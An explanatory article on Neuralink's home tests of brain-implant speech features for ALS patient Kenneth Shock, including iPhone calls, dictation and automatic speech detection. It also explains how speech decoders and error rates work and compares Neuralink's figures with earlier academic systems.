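# Neuralink's home tests of iPhone calls through a brain implant

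## What Neuralink tested in a participant's home

In October 2026 Neuralink, an American company that makes brain implants, described how Kenneth Shock, a man who has lost his speech, phoned his wife using an implant in his skull. Shock has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, also called motor neuron disease), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. As he tried to speak, the implant recorded his brain activity. Software estimated the words he intended, and an app on his iPhone turned them into a computer-generated voice that went straight into the call. Neuralink's engineers built the calling function during a 72-hour stay at Shock's home, along with several other features meant to make the implant easier to use day to day.

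The fullest account of the call is 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), an excitable article on a Chinese news portal. According to the article, Shock called his wife as soon as the engineers got the function working, using code they had written that morning. She laughed when she heard his sentences in the synthetic voice, and they began teasing each other while the engineers stood by. Neuralink later counted the call among the most memorable moments of the week.

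Phone calls mattered to the couple because they had done much of their courting by phone, which the disease later made impossible. Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*, tells much the same story on a Russian security news site and credits it to Neuralink. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, also describes the participant phoning his wife in a synthesised voice. All of them are retelling what the company published, so their agreement adds little to the company's own account.

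A phone call is harder than a conversation in person because the listener has only the sound. Someone in the room can also read the words off a screen, watch the speaker's eyes or hold up a letter board when the voice fails. But Shock's wife was about as forgiving a listener as he could have had. Unlike a clinic receptionist, she knew him, knew about the implant and could probably guess much of what he was going to say.

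### ALS, brain-computer interfaces and the N1 implant

To produce speech, the areas of the brain that control movement send commands through nerve cells called motor neurons to the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box, which have to move together within fractions of a second. ALS gradually kills the motor neurons, so a person with the disease can lose movement and speech but, as Antipov notes, still be able to put thoughts together. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) describes the typical decline in Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who received a speech implant in a different trial, called BrainGate. As the neurons serving his face and throat died, he developed dysarthria, in which weak or badly coordinated muscles blur the words, and eventually anarthria, the complete loss of articulate speech.

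A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or sound. It appeals to people with ALS because it picks up the brain's commands before they reach the damaged part of the pathway to the muscles. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop such devices. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, used his to move a cursor on a screen, Vance reports in *The Merge*. Speech came later. Both uses rely on the same principle, according to an article from The Verge that also circulates as techyes' *Neuralink bcis bet*. The brain issues commands for a finger's muscles when people try to move that finger, and similar commands for the tongue and other muscles that form sounds when they try to talk. The device picks up this activity, and the software predicts the movement or the word.

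According to Antipov, the signals arise when the participant attempts to pronounce words, and the software learns to recognise particular intentions connected with speech or with controlling a device. This is usually called attempted speech, which means trying to say words although the muscles no longer produce them clearly, or at all. Words that a person only imagines, with no attempt to move the mouth, are called inner speech. Such a system therefore does not read thoughts in general, although much of the publicity gives that impression. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page describes the company's speech research as decoding words from thought, and 凤凰网 reports that Shock merely thinks what he wants to say, with his mouth closed.

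Shock has an N1 implant in his skull, with thin threads that carry electrodes into the surface layer of his brain. A surgical robot, the R1, inserts the threads. According to subconsciousmind, an anonymous website that compares the companies in this field, the N1 has 1,024 electrodes, the most of any commercial BCI. More electrodes can record from more places, but their number alone does not determine how well the software recovers words. For home use, it matters at least as much that the N1 is wireless. Other research implants have needed a connector through the skin and a cable to a computer. Shock needs neither, which is a large part of why his engineers could think about phones and coffee shops.

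### From the operation to the October post

Shock received his implant in the VOICE study, Neuralink's early trial of the N1 for people who have lost their speech. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*, an entry on a site that monitors whether trials report their results on time, lists the study's start date as 3 October 2025 and its end date as October 2028. TrialX's *VOICE*, a copy of the registry text, says the device is intended for adults with severe and irreversible speech impairment who also have limited use of their arms and hands. The limited use of arms and hands bears on nearly everything the engineers did at Shock's home, because people who could type comfortably would already have a way to communicate without speech and would not much mind pressing a button before each sentence.

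Surgeons implanted the device in Shock in January 2026. He was the second participant in VOICE, according to insideseek's *Neuralink VOICE Trial* (2026). 凤凰网 calls him P21, which seems to mean he was the 21st person to receive a Neuralink implant. By March the company was showing him in public. In a video from that month, he sits in a chair and produces the sentence "I am the man who speaks with his mind" without moving his lips. Musk posted about the demonstration on 24 March. According to ForkLog, he stressed that the technology already worked in real-world conditions.

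On 23 April Neuralink told Shock's story at greater length. Basenor's *Neuralink Helps ALS Patient Speak Again in His Own Voice*, a post on a vendor's blog, explains that the system speaks in a voice reconstructed from recordings Shock made before his diagnosis. Basenor calls this his actual voice rather than a synthesised approximation. That contrast is misleading because a computer generates the sound either way, and the recordings are used to make it resemble Shock's voice.

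The 72-hour visit took place in the autumn, but its exact date is uncertain. In its post of 29 October, Neuralink wrote only that its engineers had "recently" visited a participant. 凤凰网 places the visit a few days before the post. Antipov reports that work on some of the prototypes continued in the weeks after the visit. If those weeks had already passed when Neuralink published the post, the visit must have happened by the first half of October. The earlier date fits better with the existence of an edited video, but it is still an inference.

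Some reports add that this was Shock's first call to his wife in seven years. The claim does not hold up well. Its source appears to be 凤凰网, where the same figure does three jobs: Shock has lived with his diagnosis for seven years, he has been paralysed for seven years, and he reaches his wife by phone after seven years. It would be odd for all three to be true, since ALS usually takes speech and movement by degrees and doctors rarely diagnose it on the day a patient makes his last call. (The same article has the paralysed man picking up the phone, so it is not a safe guide to his physical condition.)

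The other accounts of his illness point to a shorter interval. According to insideseek, Shock's voice began to change during the pandemic, and by 2024 even short talks tired him. His wife recalled that quick phone calls and easy shopping trips had ended by then. insideseek dates the diagnosis to 2024, and Basenor does too, though not consistently. Seven years before October 2026 is the autumn of 2019, before the pandemic, when Shock still had his ordinary voice if this history is right. Neither website is a strong source, and both probably drew on the same material from Neuralink. Still, they give a connected history of the illness, while 凤凰网 gives a round number. The gap was more likely two or three years, and it is unknown whether Shock managed an occasional difficult call in that time. Antipov does not say how many years the gap lasted.

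### The eight prototypes

Neuralink called the visit a hackathon, the software industry's word for a short and intensive stretch of building things. Its stated goal was to prototype as many features as possible. 凤凰网 lists eight:

- Automatic speech detection: software that recognises from brain activity when Shock is trying to speak, so that he need not press a button to start and again to stop.
- Live signal display: a picture, in real time, of how strong the signals at the implant are and how they are distributed.
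- Bloom outside the house: Neuralink's experimental mobile app, which puts the speech decoder on an iPhone, in use at a coffee shop.
- Keyboard dictation: an iPhone keyboard that enters the decoded words into whichever app is open.
- Correction: likely alternatives that appear above the keyboard when the software has got a word wrong.
- Lock-screen start: a display on the locked phone that shows whether the implant is connected and lets Shock begin speaking without unlocking it.
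- Phone calls: the generated voice sent into an ordinary iPhone call, with an optional greeting that tells the other person about the assistive device.
- The Grok agent: an AI system that carries out a task on the computer after Shock says "Hey Neuralink" in his mind and adds what he wants done.

Küstür (2026), in *Neuralink, implantla üretilen sesi iPhone aramalarına taşıdı*, found only five headings in the company's thread on X. This is compatible with the count of eight, because Neuralink described the thread as "some of the things we built", and several of the eight, such as dictation and correction, are parts of one tool that a shorter summary could easily combine.

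These all concern how the decoder is used, and none is a new implant or, as far as the accounts show, a new method of decoding speech. Before the visit, Shock could already produce sentences, but he had to tell the software by hand when to listen, which is a burden at every turn of a conversation for someone with failing hands. Musk's remark in March about real-world conditions therefore seems generous, because a system can work in a living room, with a helper nearby and a patient listener, and still be too awkward for its owner to bother using when he wants to say one short thing.

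The live display, unlike the rest, is a tool for practice. Shock can try saying a word in his mind in different ways and see immediately which attempt produces more activity. Stronger signals should be easier to decode, and Neuralink hopes to use this feedback to improve its algorithms. Küstür refers to intended or imagined actions when describing the display, so the distinction between trying to speak and imagining speech may be less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. Neuralink gave no result for the display, so it is unclear whether Shock's decoding improved after he used it.

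The test furthest from laboratory conditions was a trip to a noisy coffee shop, where Shock, accompanied by the engineers, ordered a coffee through Bloom. According to 凤凰网, it was the first time he had done this without somebody else passing on his words. Background noise is less of a problem for the implant because it records from his brain, but the barista still has to hear the phone. The order was also easy to communicate because it was short and predictable from the setting, and the barista could ask again or point at the menu. The outing shows that the implant, phone and loudspeaker worked together long enough, away from home, for a stranger to act on the output. 凤凰网 does not report how many attempts it took.

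### What the engineers built during the visit, and what came before and after

Küstür reports that Neuralink had already been working on Bloom for several months when it arrived, aiming to fit the whole speech-decoding system into a phone. The March demonstration shows that the implant and decoder were older still. The 72 hours therefore measure how quickly a few engineers could add functions to a running system with its only user present, not how long it takes to develop a system that turns brain signals into phone calls.

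Most of the new features date from the visit, according to Antipov. The clearest case is the phone call, whose code was written the same morning. The engineers also tried several versions of the correction screen during their stay before settling on the one they built into the keyboard. 凤凰网 dates all eight prototypes to the three days and adds that the team did weeks of ordinary work in hours. Antipov, however, says that some of the prototypes were refined further in the following weeks, without naming them. A feature shown in the 29 October video may therefore be a later, smoother version than the one Shock first tried at home, except where the video shows events that plainly happened during the stay, such as the call to his wife.

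The engineers worked in the house so that they could correct problems quickly. They watched Shock use the interface in his daily life, took comments from him and his family, and changed the programs while they were there. In a laboratory, a researcher usually decides when a trial begins, so a participant may never notice that starting the software is a nuisance. At home, he encounters that problem every time he wants to say something. But the tests are limited as evidence of how well the interface would work for ordinary users, who won't have the people who wrote the software in the next room to fix any fault within minutes.

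The implant and its new features remain experimental. Only participants in Neuralink's trials have the implant, and the company did not present the features as a finished product. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave Neuralink's speech device a Breakthrough Device designation, according to subconsciousmind. This designation is meant to speed up the development and review of a promising device, but it does not approve the device for sale.

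Neuralink also published no measurements for what it had built. Küstür found no figures in the thread on accuracy, delay or long-term reliability that would allow a comparison. The thread also gave no error rate for the automatic speech detection and no indication of how it might vary between users. Without such figures, the same post can be read quite differently. Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, reports that the link between Bloom and the phone call gave the other party good sound quality, while Küstür treats clear and consistent sound as something the company was aiming for. Küstür's reading is safer, because a husband and wife could have a single cheerful call over a connection of good or mediocre quality. Neuralink had released speed and error figures the day before, but they came from one participant's first week of speech decoding and did not cover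 the detector, the keyboard or the calls.

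## Turning attempted speech into words

Before Bloom could play anything into the call, software called a decoder had to estimate Shock's intended words from his recorded brain activity. Any errors in the resulting text would carry over into the voice his wife heard. Neuralink has described this part of its system only in outline. ForkLog reported in March that the software decodes phonemes (the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds in "bat" and "cat"), combines them into words and plays them in Shock's original voice. University teams have published similar decoders in far more detail, and their work is the best guide to how Neuralink's probably works, but the company has not released enough information for anyone to check.

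### One phrase, from brain to text

When a man with a speech implant tries to say "bring my coat", his motor cortex, the part of the brain that issues movement commands, sends signals meant for his muscles, such as those to close the lips for the "b" and raise the back of the tongue for the "k" sound in "coat". The muscles no longer respond properly, but electrodes close to the neurons pick up the small voltage changes that accompany the commands. According to Antipov, the N1's electrodes sit in areas associated with movement and speech. TweakTown's *Elon Musk's Neuralink is now letting people talk with their minds* describes the location only as "the speech part of the brain". Neither gives the exact spot, which matters because different patches of motor cortex deal mainly with different parts of the body. Threads placed a centimetre or two away might pick up a lot about the hand and little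 about the tongue.

When a neuron fires, it gives off an electrical pulse, called a spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The university decoders count the spikes at each electrode in short windows, typically of 20 milliseconds. If the man speaks at 75 words a minute, his three words take 2.4 seconds, or 120 windows. This produces a grid of spike counts, with a row for each electrode and a column for each window. News reports on Neuralink's trial don't cover this step, so this description is based only on the academic systems, but any decoder that records from individual neurons needs a similar step.

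A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then converts the grid into a probability for each of the roughly 40 phonemes of English, and another for silence, many times a second. If the man tries to say "bring my coat", most of the phrase might come through clearly. The first sound of "coat" is harder to identify because the back of the tongue makes the same movement for "k" and "g", and the main difference is whether the voice box vibrates. If the network gave "g" a probability of 50% and "k" 45%, software that simply chose the most likely sound at each moment would produce "bring my goat".

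Recognising phonemes instead of whole words greatly reduces the practice needed. A network that recognised whole words would need examples of every word in the vocabulary. With phonemes, the network has only to learn about 40 units, which it can then combine into words that the user never attempted during training.

A language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is, makes the final choice. It combines two numbers for each candidate: how well the sounds fit the signals, and how likely people are to say those words. If "coat" follows "bring my" in 2 cases out of 1,000 and "goat" in 5 out of 100,000, the scores are

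- coat: 0.45 × 0.002 = 0.0009
- goat: 0.50 × 0.00005 = 0.000025

"Coat" wins by 36 to 1, although the signals slightly favoured "goat". (The numbers are made up, but published decoders weigh sound against likelihood in much this way.)

The decoder that a team at the University of California, Davis, built for Casey Harrell chooses among whole sentences. According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it generated the 100 most likely sentences for each attempt to speak. The researchers then ranked them by combining the outputs of three programs: the network that had produced the phonemes, a search program that turned phonemes into word sequences, and OPT, a large language model already trained on ordinary text. A text-to-speech program read the top-ranked sentence aloud.

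The language model also causes errors. It is more likely to get unusual names, family jokes and medical terms wrong, and it cannot produce a word that is missing from its vocabulary. Because it favours likely sentences, its mistakes tend to be plausible. Someone reading garbled text knows that something went wrong, but a listener on the phone who hears a fluent request for the wrong thing may believe it.

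Neuralink has confirmed some of this chain. The table follows the phrase through it.

| Step | "Bring my coat" at this point | What supports it for Neuralink |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Voltage changes near neurons that control speech movements | Antipov and TweakTown both describe it; exact location undisclosed |
| Counting spikes | About 120 windows, with one count per electrode in each | Academic systems only |
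| Phonemes | Nine sounds with probabilities, "k" and "g" nearly tied | ForkLog reports that the software decodes phonemes; type of network undisclosed |
| Words | "Coat" ahead of "goat" | ForkLog reports that it combines phonemes into words; the language model comes from academic systems |
| Voice | The finished text, read aloud | TweakTown describes text first, then speech |

Neuralink would like to drop the design choice in the last row. In March its engineer Skyler Granatir said the company wanted to go directly from brain to voice in real time, according to Noqta, a technology site. That would avoid the wait for finished text, which is a bigger problem in a live call than on a screen.

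### Trying to speak and imagining speech

The man in the example tries to say his sentence. A decoder for inner speech would spare him that effort by letting him imagine saying it instead. Most published systems use attempted speech because an attempt sends real commands to the motor cortex's usual targets and produces stronger activity. Imagined words produce similar patterns in the motor cortex, but the weaker signal is harder to separate from noise. Attempts are also deliberate, which makes it easier to keep private thoughts out of the output.

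Trying to talk with failing muscles can be slow and tiring, particularly if it takes breath, and a decoder cannot produce words faster than the user attempts them. For somebody who wants a long phone call in the evening, a weaker signal that takes no effort to produce might eventually be better.

A person can attempt to speak aloud, with breath and voice, or to mouth the words silently. In a 2023 study by Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University, a woman with ALS did both, and the decoder worked about as well with her silent attempts. Shock's lips stay still in the video of Neuralink's March demonstration, but that doesn't mean he is only imagining the words. His muscles may not respond, or he may have learned to make attempts too slight to see.

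Descriptions of such studies often confuse attempting to speak with imagining it. Brown University (2023), one of the institutions behind the Stanford work, announced that the woman's words appeared on the screen just by her thinking of saying them, then said in the next sentence that she was attempting to speak. Antipov's description of the signals suggests that Shock was attempting to speak, though the distinction may have become less clear as he tried different ways of "saying" words during the visit.

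### Training sentences

Engineers have to calibrate the decoder for each user because the threads land in slightly different places in every recipient and no two people's neurons behave alike. They show the participant a sentence, ask him to try to say it, and store the recorded brain activity with the text. Neuralink uses this method too. According to Noqta, Granatir said the team would guide Shock through some sentences and use the data to "map neural intent to words".

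The text supplies the correct answer. The software can look up the nine phonemes of "bring my coat" in order, and training gradually adjusts the network until it gives that sequence a higher probability when it receives the same signals. Timing is harder, because when a person cannot talk, no recording shows when each sound began. The "k" might have come 1.4 or 1.7 seconds into the attempt. The academic teams solved this by having the training program consider every possible timing of the phonemes and raise the combined probability of all these timings. After enough sentences, the right timing emerges because only that one fits the data consistently.

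This now takes much less practice. The two best-known decoders of 2023 needed about 17 hours of recordings, spread over at least 13 days. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reports that Harrell's decoder reached 99.6% word accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary in his first session, after 30 minutes. In the next session, the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and with another 1.4 hours of training data the accuracy was 90.2%. It later rose to 97.5% and, Yehya writes for UC Davis, stayed there as the team continued collecting data.

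Trying to speak for two hours takes effort for a person with ALS, but some might not be able to manage 17 hours. The two-hour figure also makes Neuralink's claim of a good result within a week believable, because a week leaves time for several sessions as long as Harrell's first two.

Calibration sentences differ from conversation. The participant reads them off a screen at a steady pace in a quiet room, without having to think of what to say. On the phone, he pauses, changes his mind, laughs and gives one-word answers. A decoder trained mostly on read sentences may do worse with conversational speech, and it is hard to predict how much worse from its accuracy on the training task. Brain signals also drift from day to day, so the decoder may need further calibration.

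### The live signal display

Calibration fits the software to the user, while the display that Neuralink's engineers built during the visit lets the user adjust to the software. The problem it addresses, according to 凤凰网, is that recipients do not know which way of "thinking" a word makes their neurons fire most strongly and clearly. Shock could see the decoded words, but a wrong word gave him very little guidance, since the fault might lie in his attempt, the network or the language model.

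The display lets him vary the force or pace of an attempt and keep whichever version produces the most activity. 凤凰网 calls this closed-loop neurofeedback, training in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measure of it.

The idea is sensible, but more activity helps a decoder only if the activity differs from one sound to another. If Shock puts extra effort into every sound, activity may rise at every electrode while "k" and "g" remain just as hard to tell apart. The picture of where the activity appears could help, because two sounds that produce activity at different groups of electrodes should be easier to separate. It is still a rough guide, and a person can hardly judge hundreds of channels by eye.

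The network learned from Shock's old way of attempting speech. If he finds a stronger way and switches to it, the signals will no longer match the old examples, and errors may rise until he has recorded new sentences. A simple test could settle whether the display is worth the trouble. Shock would attempt the same set of sentences both ways, with the decoder trained equally on each, and the engineers would count the errors.

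### How to count the errors

Researchers count errors with the word error rate. They line up the decoded sentence with the intended one and count the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of intended words

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. Suppose the man means "please bring my coat from the car" and the decoder produces "please bring my goat from car now". It has substituted "goat" for "coat", deleted "the" and inserted "now". That makes three errors in seven intended words, an error rate of 43%. Word accuracy is generally 100% minus the error rate, so an accuracy of 97.5% corresponds to an error rate of 2.5%.

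Word error rate counts every error equally. Leaving out "the" does no harm, but a wrong noun can send someone to the wrong building, and dropping "not" from "do not call the doctor" reverses the instruction with only one error in five words. People can therefore find one system much easier to understand than another with the same error rate.

If errors fell at random, a decoder with a 5.8% word error rate would get a ten-word sentence entirely right about 55% of the time (0.942 to the tenth power). At a 23.8% error rate, the figure would be about 7%, and at 2.5%, about 78%. Real errors cluster in difficult sentences, so the share of perfect sentences is probably somewhat higher. A difference of a few percentage points in the error rate can therefore determine whether a conversation flows or keeps stopping for corrections.

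A larger vocabulary also makes decoding harder, because more words have similar signals. With only 50 possible words, even a blurred signal is usually enough to identify the right one. The Stanford decoder, tested with the same woman and the same implant, had an error rate of 9.1% on a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% on a 125,000-word one. The large vocabulary is still the better goal, because nobody can hold an ordinary phone call in 50 words. According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*, 125,000 words is more than twice the vocabulary of an average college-educated adult.

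### From 50 words in 2021 to Harrell's decoder

The first decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of only 50 words, according to Scientific American. Two systems with much larger vocabularies followed in August 2023. In one, Willett and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the cortex and decoded their participant's attempted speech at 62 words a minute. Brown University noted that this was more than three times the previous record for communication through an implant, though English speakers converse at about 160 words a minute.

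Sean Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, worked with a woman whom a stroke had left severely paralysed. Their electrodes lay on the surface of the brain. The system produced text at 78 words a minute, along with a synthetic voice and an avatar, an on-screen face that moved as it spoke. Its error rate was 25.5% with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. (Scientific American credits the system with a potential 30,000 terms, but the error rate belongs to the smaller list.)

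Both systems got about one word in four wrong, and Scientific American notes that this limited their use. A listener in the room could perhaps have worked out the meaning from the screen and the situation, but doing so over the phone would have been exhausting.

Nicholas Card and colleagues at UC Davis reduced the error rate in 2024 with Harrell's decoder. By the final session it was 2.5% with the 125,000-word vocabulary, and Harrell averaged 31.6 words a minute, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*. That is half the Stanford speed, probably largely because Harrell set his own pace and his weakened muscles made each attempt slow. David Brandman, one of the researchers, told Yehya that the decoder understood Harrell better than many commercial smartphone apps understand a person's voice. The comparison slightly favors the decoder, since phone apps have to handle strangers in noisy places,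 but it would have been implausible a year earlier.

The same team has since published a longer study of Harrell's use at home. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports the study's headline figure.

### Neuralink's 75 words a minute

On 28 October 2026, the day before the post about the home visit, Neuralink released its first speed and error figures from the VOICE study. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The company said that Nader Pouratian, who leads the study, had presented the data at the annual meeting of NEALS, a consortium of ALS researchers.

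An error rate of 5.8% means about one wrong word in 17. At 75 words a minute, that is about 4.4 wrong words a minute (75 × 0.058), or one roughly every 14 seconds. The same calculation allows a rough comparison with the earlier studies.

| System | Words a minute | Word error rate | Vocabulary | Wrong words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 | 14.8 |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25.5% | 1,024 | 19.9 |
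| UC Davis, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 125,000 | 0.8 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 | 4.4 |

Neuralink's system has the best reported combination of speed and accuracy of the four. It is nearly as fast as the San Francisco system, with less than a quarter of its error rate, and more than twice as fast as Harrell's. 老孙去也 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, warns against ranking the systems because the teams used different electrodes, vocabularies and tests. The warning is fair, and the participants differed too. With the same software, a person whose mouth still moves fairly well may attempt words at twice the pace of someone in a later stage of ALS.

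The figures are not implausible. Harrell's decoder was 90.2% accurate in its second session and 97.5% accurate months later, and 94.2% within a week falls between the two. The N1 also has many more electrodes than the 256 in Harrell's brain, though they may not all yield useful signals.

The reports do not name the participant who reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in his first week. He may have been Shock, whose story Neuralink told the next day, but VOICE had at least three participants by September, when Neuralink released a video of a man called Terry. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) identifies Terry as the third. There is also a slight reason to doubt that the fast participant was Shock. Shock received his implant in January, and in March, according to Noqta, the team was still describing delays and problems with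 accuracy, which does not fit well with such a strong early result, though the team may have been understating its progress.

The choice of participant also matters because a company with several people in a trial can publish the result of whichever one did best. According to 凤凰网, VOICE is to enrol about six people, and its main measure is the number of adverse events from the device or surgery within 12 months of implantation, with speech performance as a secondary measure. Results for all participants, including anyone whose decoder worked poorly, would give a much better idea of what the next recipient could expect.

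Reports also differ on when "the first week" began. 凤凰网 counts from the start of use, while 老孙去也 counts from the implantation. These would be different weeks if the participant began speech training only some weeks after the operation. 凤凰网 cites the company's post directly, so its wording is probably closer to the original.

The largest gaps in the public information concern the test itself. 凤凰网 notes that Neuralink has not disclosed what kind of task the participant performed or how text and voice output each performed. 老孙去也 adds that it is unclear whether 75 words a minute is an average or a peak, and whether the participant knew the text in advance. Any of these details could change what the result means. For example, a peak might come from one short, easy sentence, while an average might leave out the pauses between sentences. Leaving out pauses is reasonable for measuring a decoder,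 but it makes conversation look faster than it is.

The reports also don't give the number of words in the test. If the participant attempted 50 sentences of six words, an error rate of 5.8% would rest on about 17 errors, and chance alone could easily have put it anywhere from roughly 3% to 8%.

Tests in this field normally use prompted sentences, shown on a screen, because researchers can't count errors without knowing what the person meant to say. Harrell's 90.2% came from this kind of copying task, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*, and 老孙去也 notes that the 99.2% accuracy in the team's later study also applies to prompted sentences. In free conversation, the speaker has to mark the wrong words afterwards, which is slow and depends on his memory and patience.

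Copying sentences removes much of the difficulty of a phone call, because the speaker never has to decide what to say. Test sentences may also be more ordinary than real talk, which helps the language model. In September, Paradromics, a Texas company with a competing implant, announced that its first participant had moved beyond sentences chosen by researchers to picking her own words, answering open-ended questions and speaking with her grandchildren in a live phone call. Paradromics has a product to promote, as Neuralink does, but it said what the task was. Readers of Neuralink's figures cannot tell whether the 5.8% came from someone choosing their own words or reading from a screen.

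## Starting and stopping without a button

Until the home visit, Shock had to press a button before and after everything he said. ALS makes buttons harder to use over time, and a man who can work a switch with one finger this year may not be able to next year. He would then need someone else to press the button, however well the decoder worked.

The presses also take time, and they most slow short remarks such as "yes", "really?" and "hang on", which make up much of a phone call. At 75 words a minute, "I love you" takes 2.4 seconds. If each of the two presses took two seconds (a made-up but plausible figure for a weak hand), the phrase would take 6.4 seconds, an effective speed of 28 words a minute. A 20-word sentence would slow only to 60 words a minute.

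A big advantage of the button is that pressing it shows Shock means to be heard. Any automatic replacement has to infer this from his brain activity and will sometimes be wrong.

### The "I love you" video

A 23-second video from September 2026, which Neuralink posted with the caption "A beautiful surprise", shows a participant using the manual system to say "I love you" in a synthetic voice. Афонина (2026), in *Немой пациент смог сказать «Я люблю тебя» с помощью мозгового импланта*, describes a man silently forming the intention to say the words and a woman hugging him when she hears them. According to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026), he started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it.

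Reports differ on who he was. The News International names Shock, as does *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Quintet and זרחין (2026), in *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול*, name Terry, the third participant in VOICE.

It was almost certainly Terry. Quintet describes a film about him that Neuralink posted on Friday 18 September, which follows him from the business dinners where his speech first slurred to the moment when he says "I, I love you" to his wife. זרחין tells the same story with stills from Neuralink's footage. If the clip shows someone else, then two participants told their wives the same thing on camera in the same week. iXBT's article appeared the evening before the film, when reporters had only the short clip. Афонина links to the company's post of the clip and names nobody, which suggests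 that the post didn't either. Shock was an easy guess because he was the best-known person in the trial. iXBT adds that his wife calls the restored voice "Original Ken", but that doesn't show that he is the person in the clip.

The speaker's identity matters because the two men may have different implants. According to Quintet, Terry's has 3,000 recording channels, about three times the 1,024 electrodes usually given for the N1, so it may be a newer version than Shock's. Terry's results may therefore not carry over to Shock's implant.

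Only The News International reports the three steps, and it probably got the speaker wrong, so they should be treated with some caution. But they fit what 凤凰网 reports about Shock's button, and if both men had to start the system manually, the manual control was probably a standard part of Neuralink's software. "Confirmed" may mean that Terry signalled he had finished, or that he read the decoded words and approved them before the computer played them. Approval would be slower, but it would let him catch wrongly decoded words and sentences he never meant to send, which he couldn't do with a system that starts, stops and speaks by itself.

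### Recognising an attempt to speak

The button's replacement is called neural voice activity detection. Phones and video-call programs also use voice activity detection, but they detect speech in the sound from a microphone. Shock produces no usable sound, so the software has to find the start and end of his speech in the signals from his implant.

Neuralink's film of Terry shows why this is possible. According to Quintet, the engineers could watch his channels in real time, and the channels became active when he tried to speak. Telling speech from silence is much easier than telling "k" from "g", because the software needs only one answer from all the channels together.

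凤凰网 reports that Neuralink's detector monitors the implant's signals continuously and separates a resting brain from one whose motor cortex is preparing to speak. When it finds an attempt, the app starts decoding, and when the attempt ends, decoding stops. The company has not explained the method. A typical design would work roughly like this:

1. Every 20 milliseconds, a small neural network estimates the probability that the user is attempting speech.
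2. The software averages the last few estimates, so that a single burst of noise does not count.
3. If the average rises above a threshold, decoding starts.
4. If the average stays below the threshold for a set time, decoding stops.

凤凰网 says that decoding begins within milliseconds. That is unlikely if the detector resembles this one, because averaging even ten estimates takes a fifth of a second. The software can still avoid losing words by keeping the last second of signals in memory and, once it recognises an attempt, decoding from slightly before that point.

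Neuralink's detector is new to Shock, but academic teams had built such detectors years earlier. In 2021 David Moses and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, who made the 50-word decoder, reported that they could detect 98% of their participant's attempts to say single words. They worked this out afterwards from recordings in which the participant responded to prompts on a screen. Harrell's decoder in 2024 started by itself when he tried to talk. It ended a sentence when he chose an on-screen button with his eyes, or after he had been silent for a few seconds.

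### Where to set the threshold

The threshold determines which mistakes the software makes. Suppose the detector's estimate is about 5% when Shock rests and 90% when he is mid-word. A soft first sound might raise it to only 40%, and so might a cough or a swallow, because the motor cortex areas that move the tongue and throat for speech also move them for other things. With the threshold at 70%, the software ignores the cough but may miss the soft first sound, while lowering the threshold to 30% makes it respond to both.

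Missing the start of a sentence can reverse its meaning. At 75 words a minute, each word takes 0.8 seconds, so a detector that reacts a second late and has no stored signals to fall back on loses the whole first word, and "Don't come tonight" becomes "come tonight".

Detecting the end of a sentence depends more on the waiting time. If Shock tries to say "pick me up at six thirty" and hesitates for half a second after "six", a detector that waits only 0.4 seconds will end the sentence there, telling his wife to come half an hour too early. Waiting two seconds would keep the sentence whole. But if the voice plays only after the sentence ends, this would delay every reply by two seconds, and anything Shock mutters to himself in that time may be included in the sentence.

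False starts are the opposite error. Imagine a detector that makes one false start in every 100 silent minutes, which sounds rare. If Shock is awake for 16 hours and talks for one of them, he has 900 silent minutes a day:

900 ÷ 100 = 9 unintended activations a day

An accuracy percentage would hide this. Those 900 minutes contain 54,000 seconds, so a detector with nine false seconds a day is right 99.98% of the time, while one that was right 99.9% of the time would produce 54 false seconds. False starts per hour is a far more useful figure for a device that runs all day, but Neuralink has published neither that nor an accuracy percentage.

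The next table shows the trade-off with made-up numbers for a man who starts 300 remarks a day.

| Threshold | Remarks missed or clipped | False starts in 900 silent minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 9 |
| Medium | 12 | 3 |
| High | 30 | 1 |

No row is best for every use. If the words appear only on Shock's screen, a false start irritates him only briefly, and the low threshold is probably right. On an open phone line, the listener hears the words before Shock can delete them. His wife would laugh off a stray sentence, but a bank's automated menu might act on it. Raising the threshold when a call begins and lowering it afterwards would make sense, though none of the accounts mentions such a setting.

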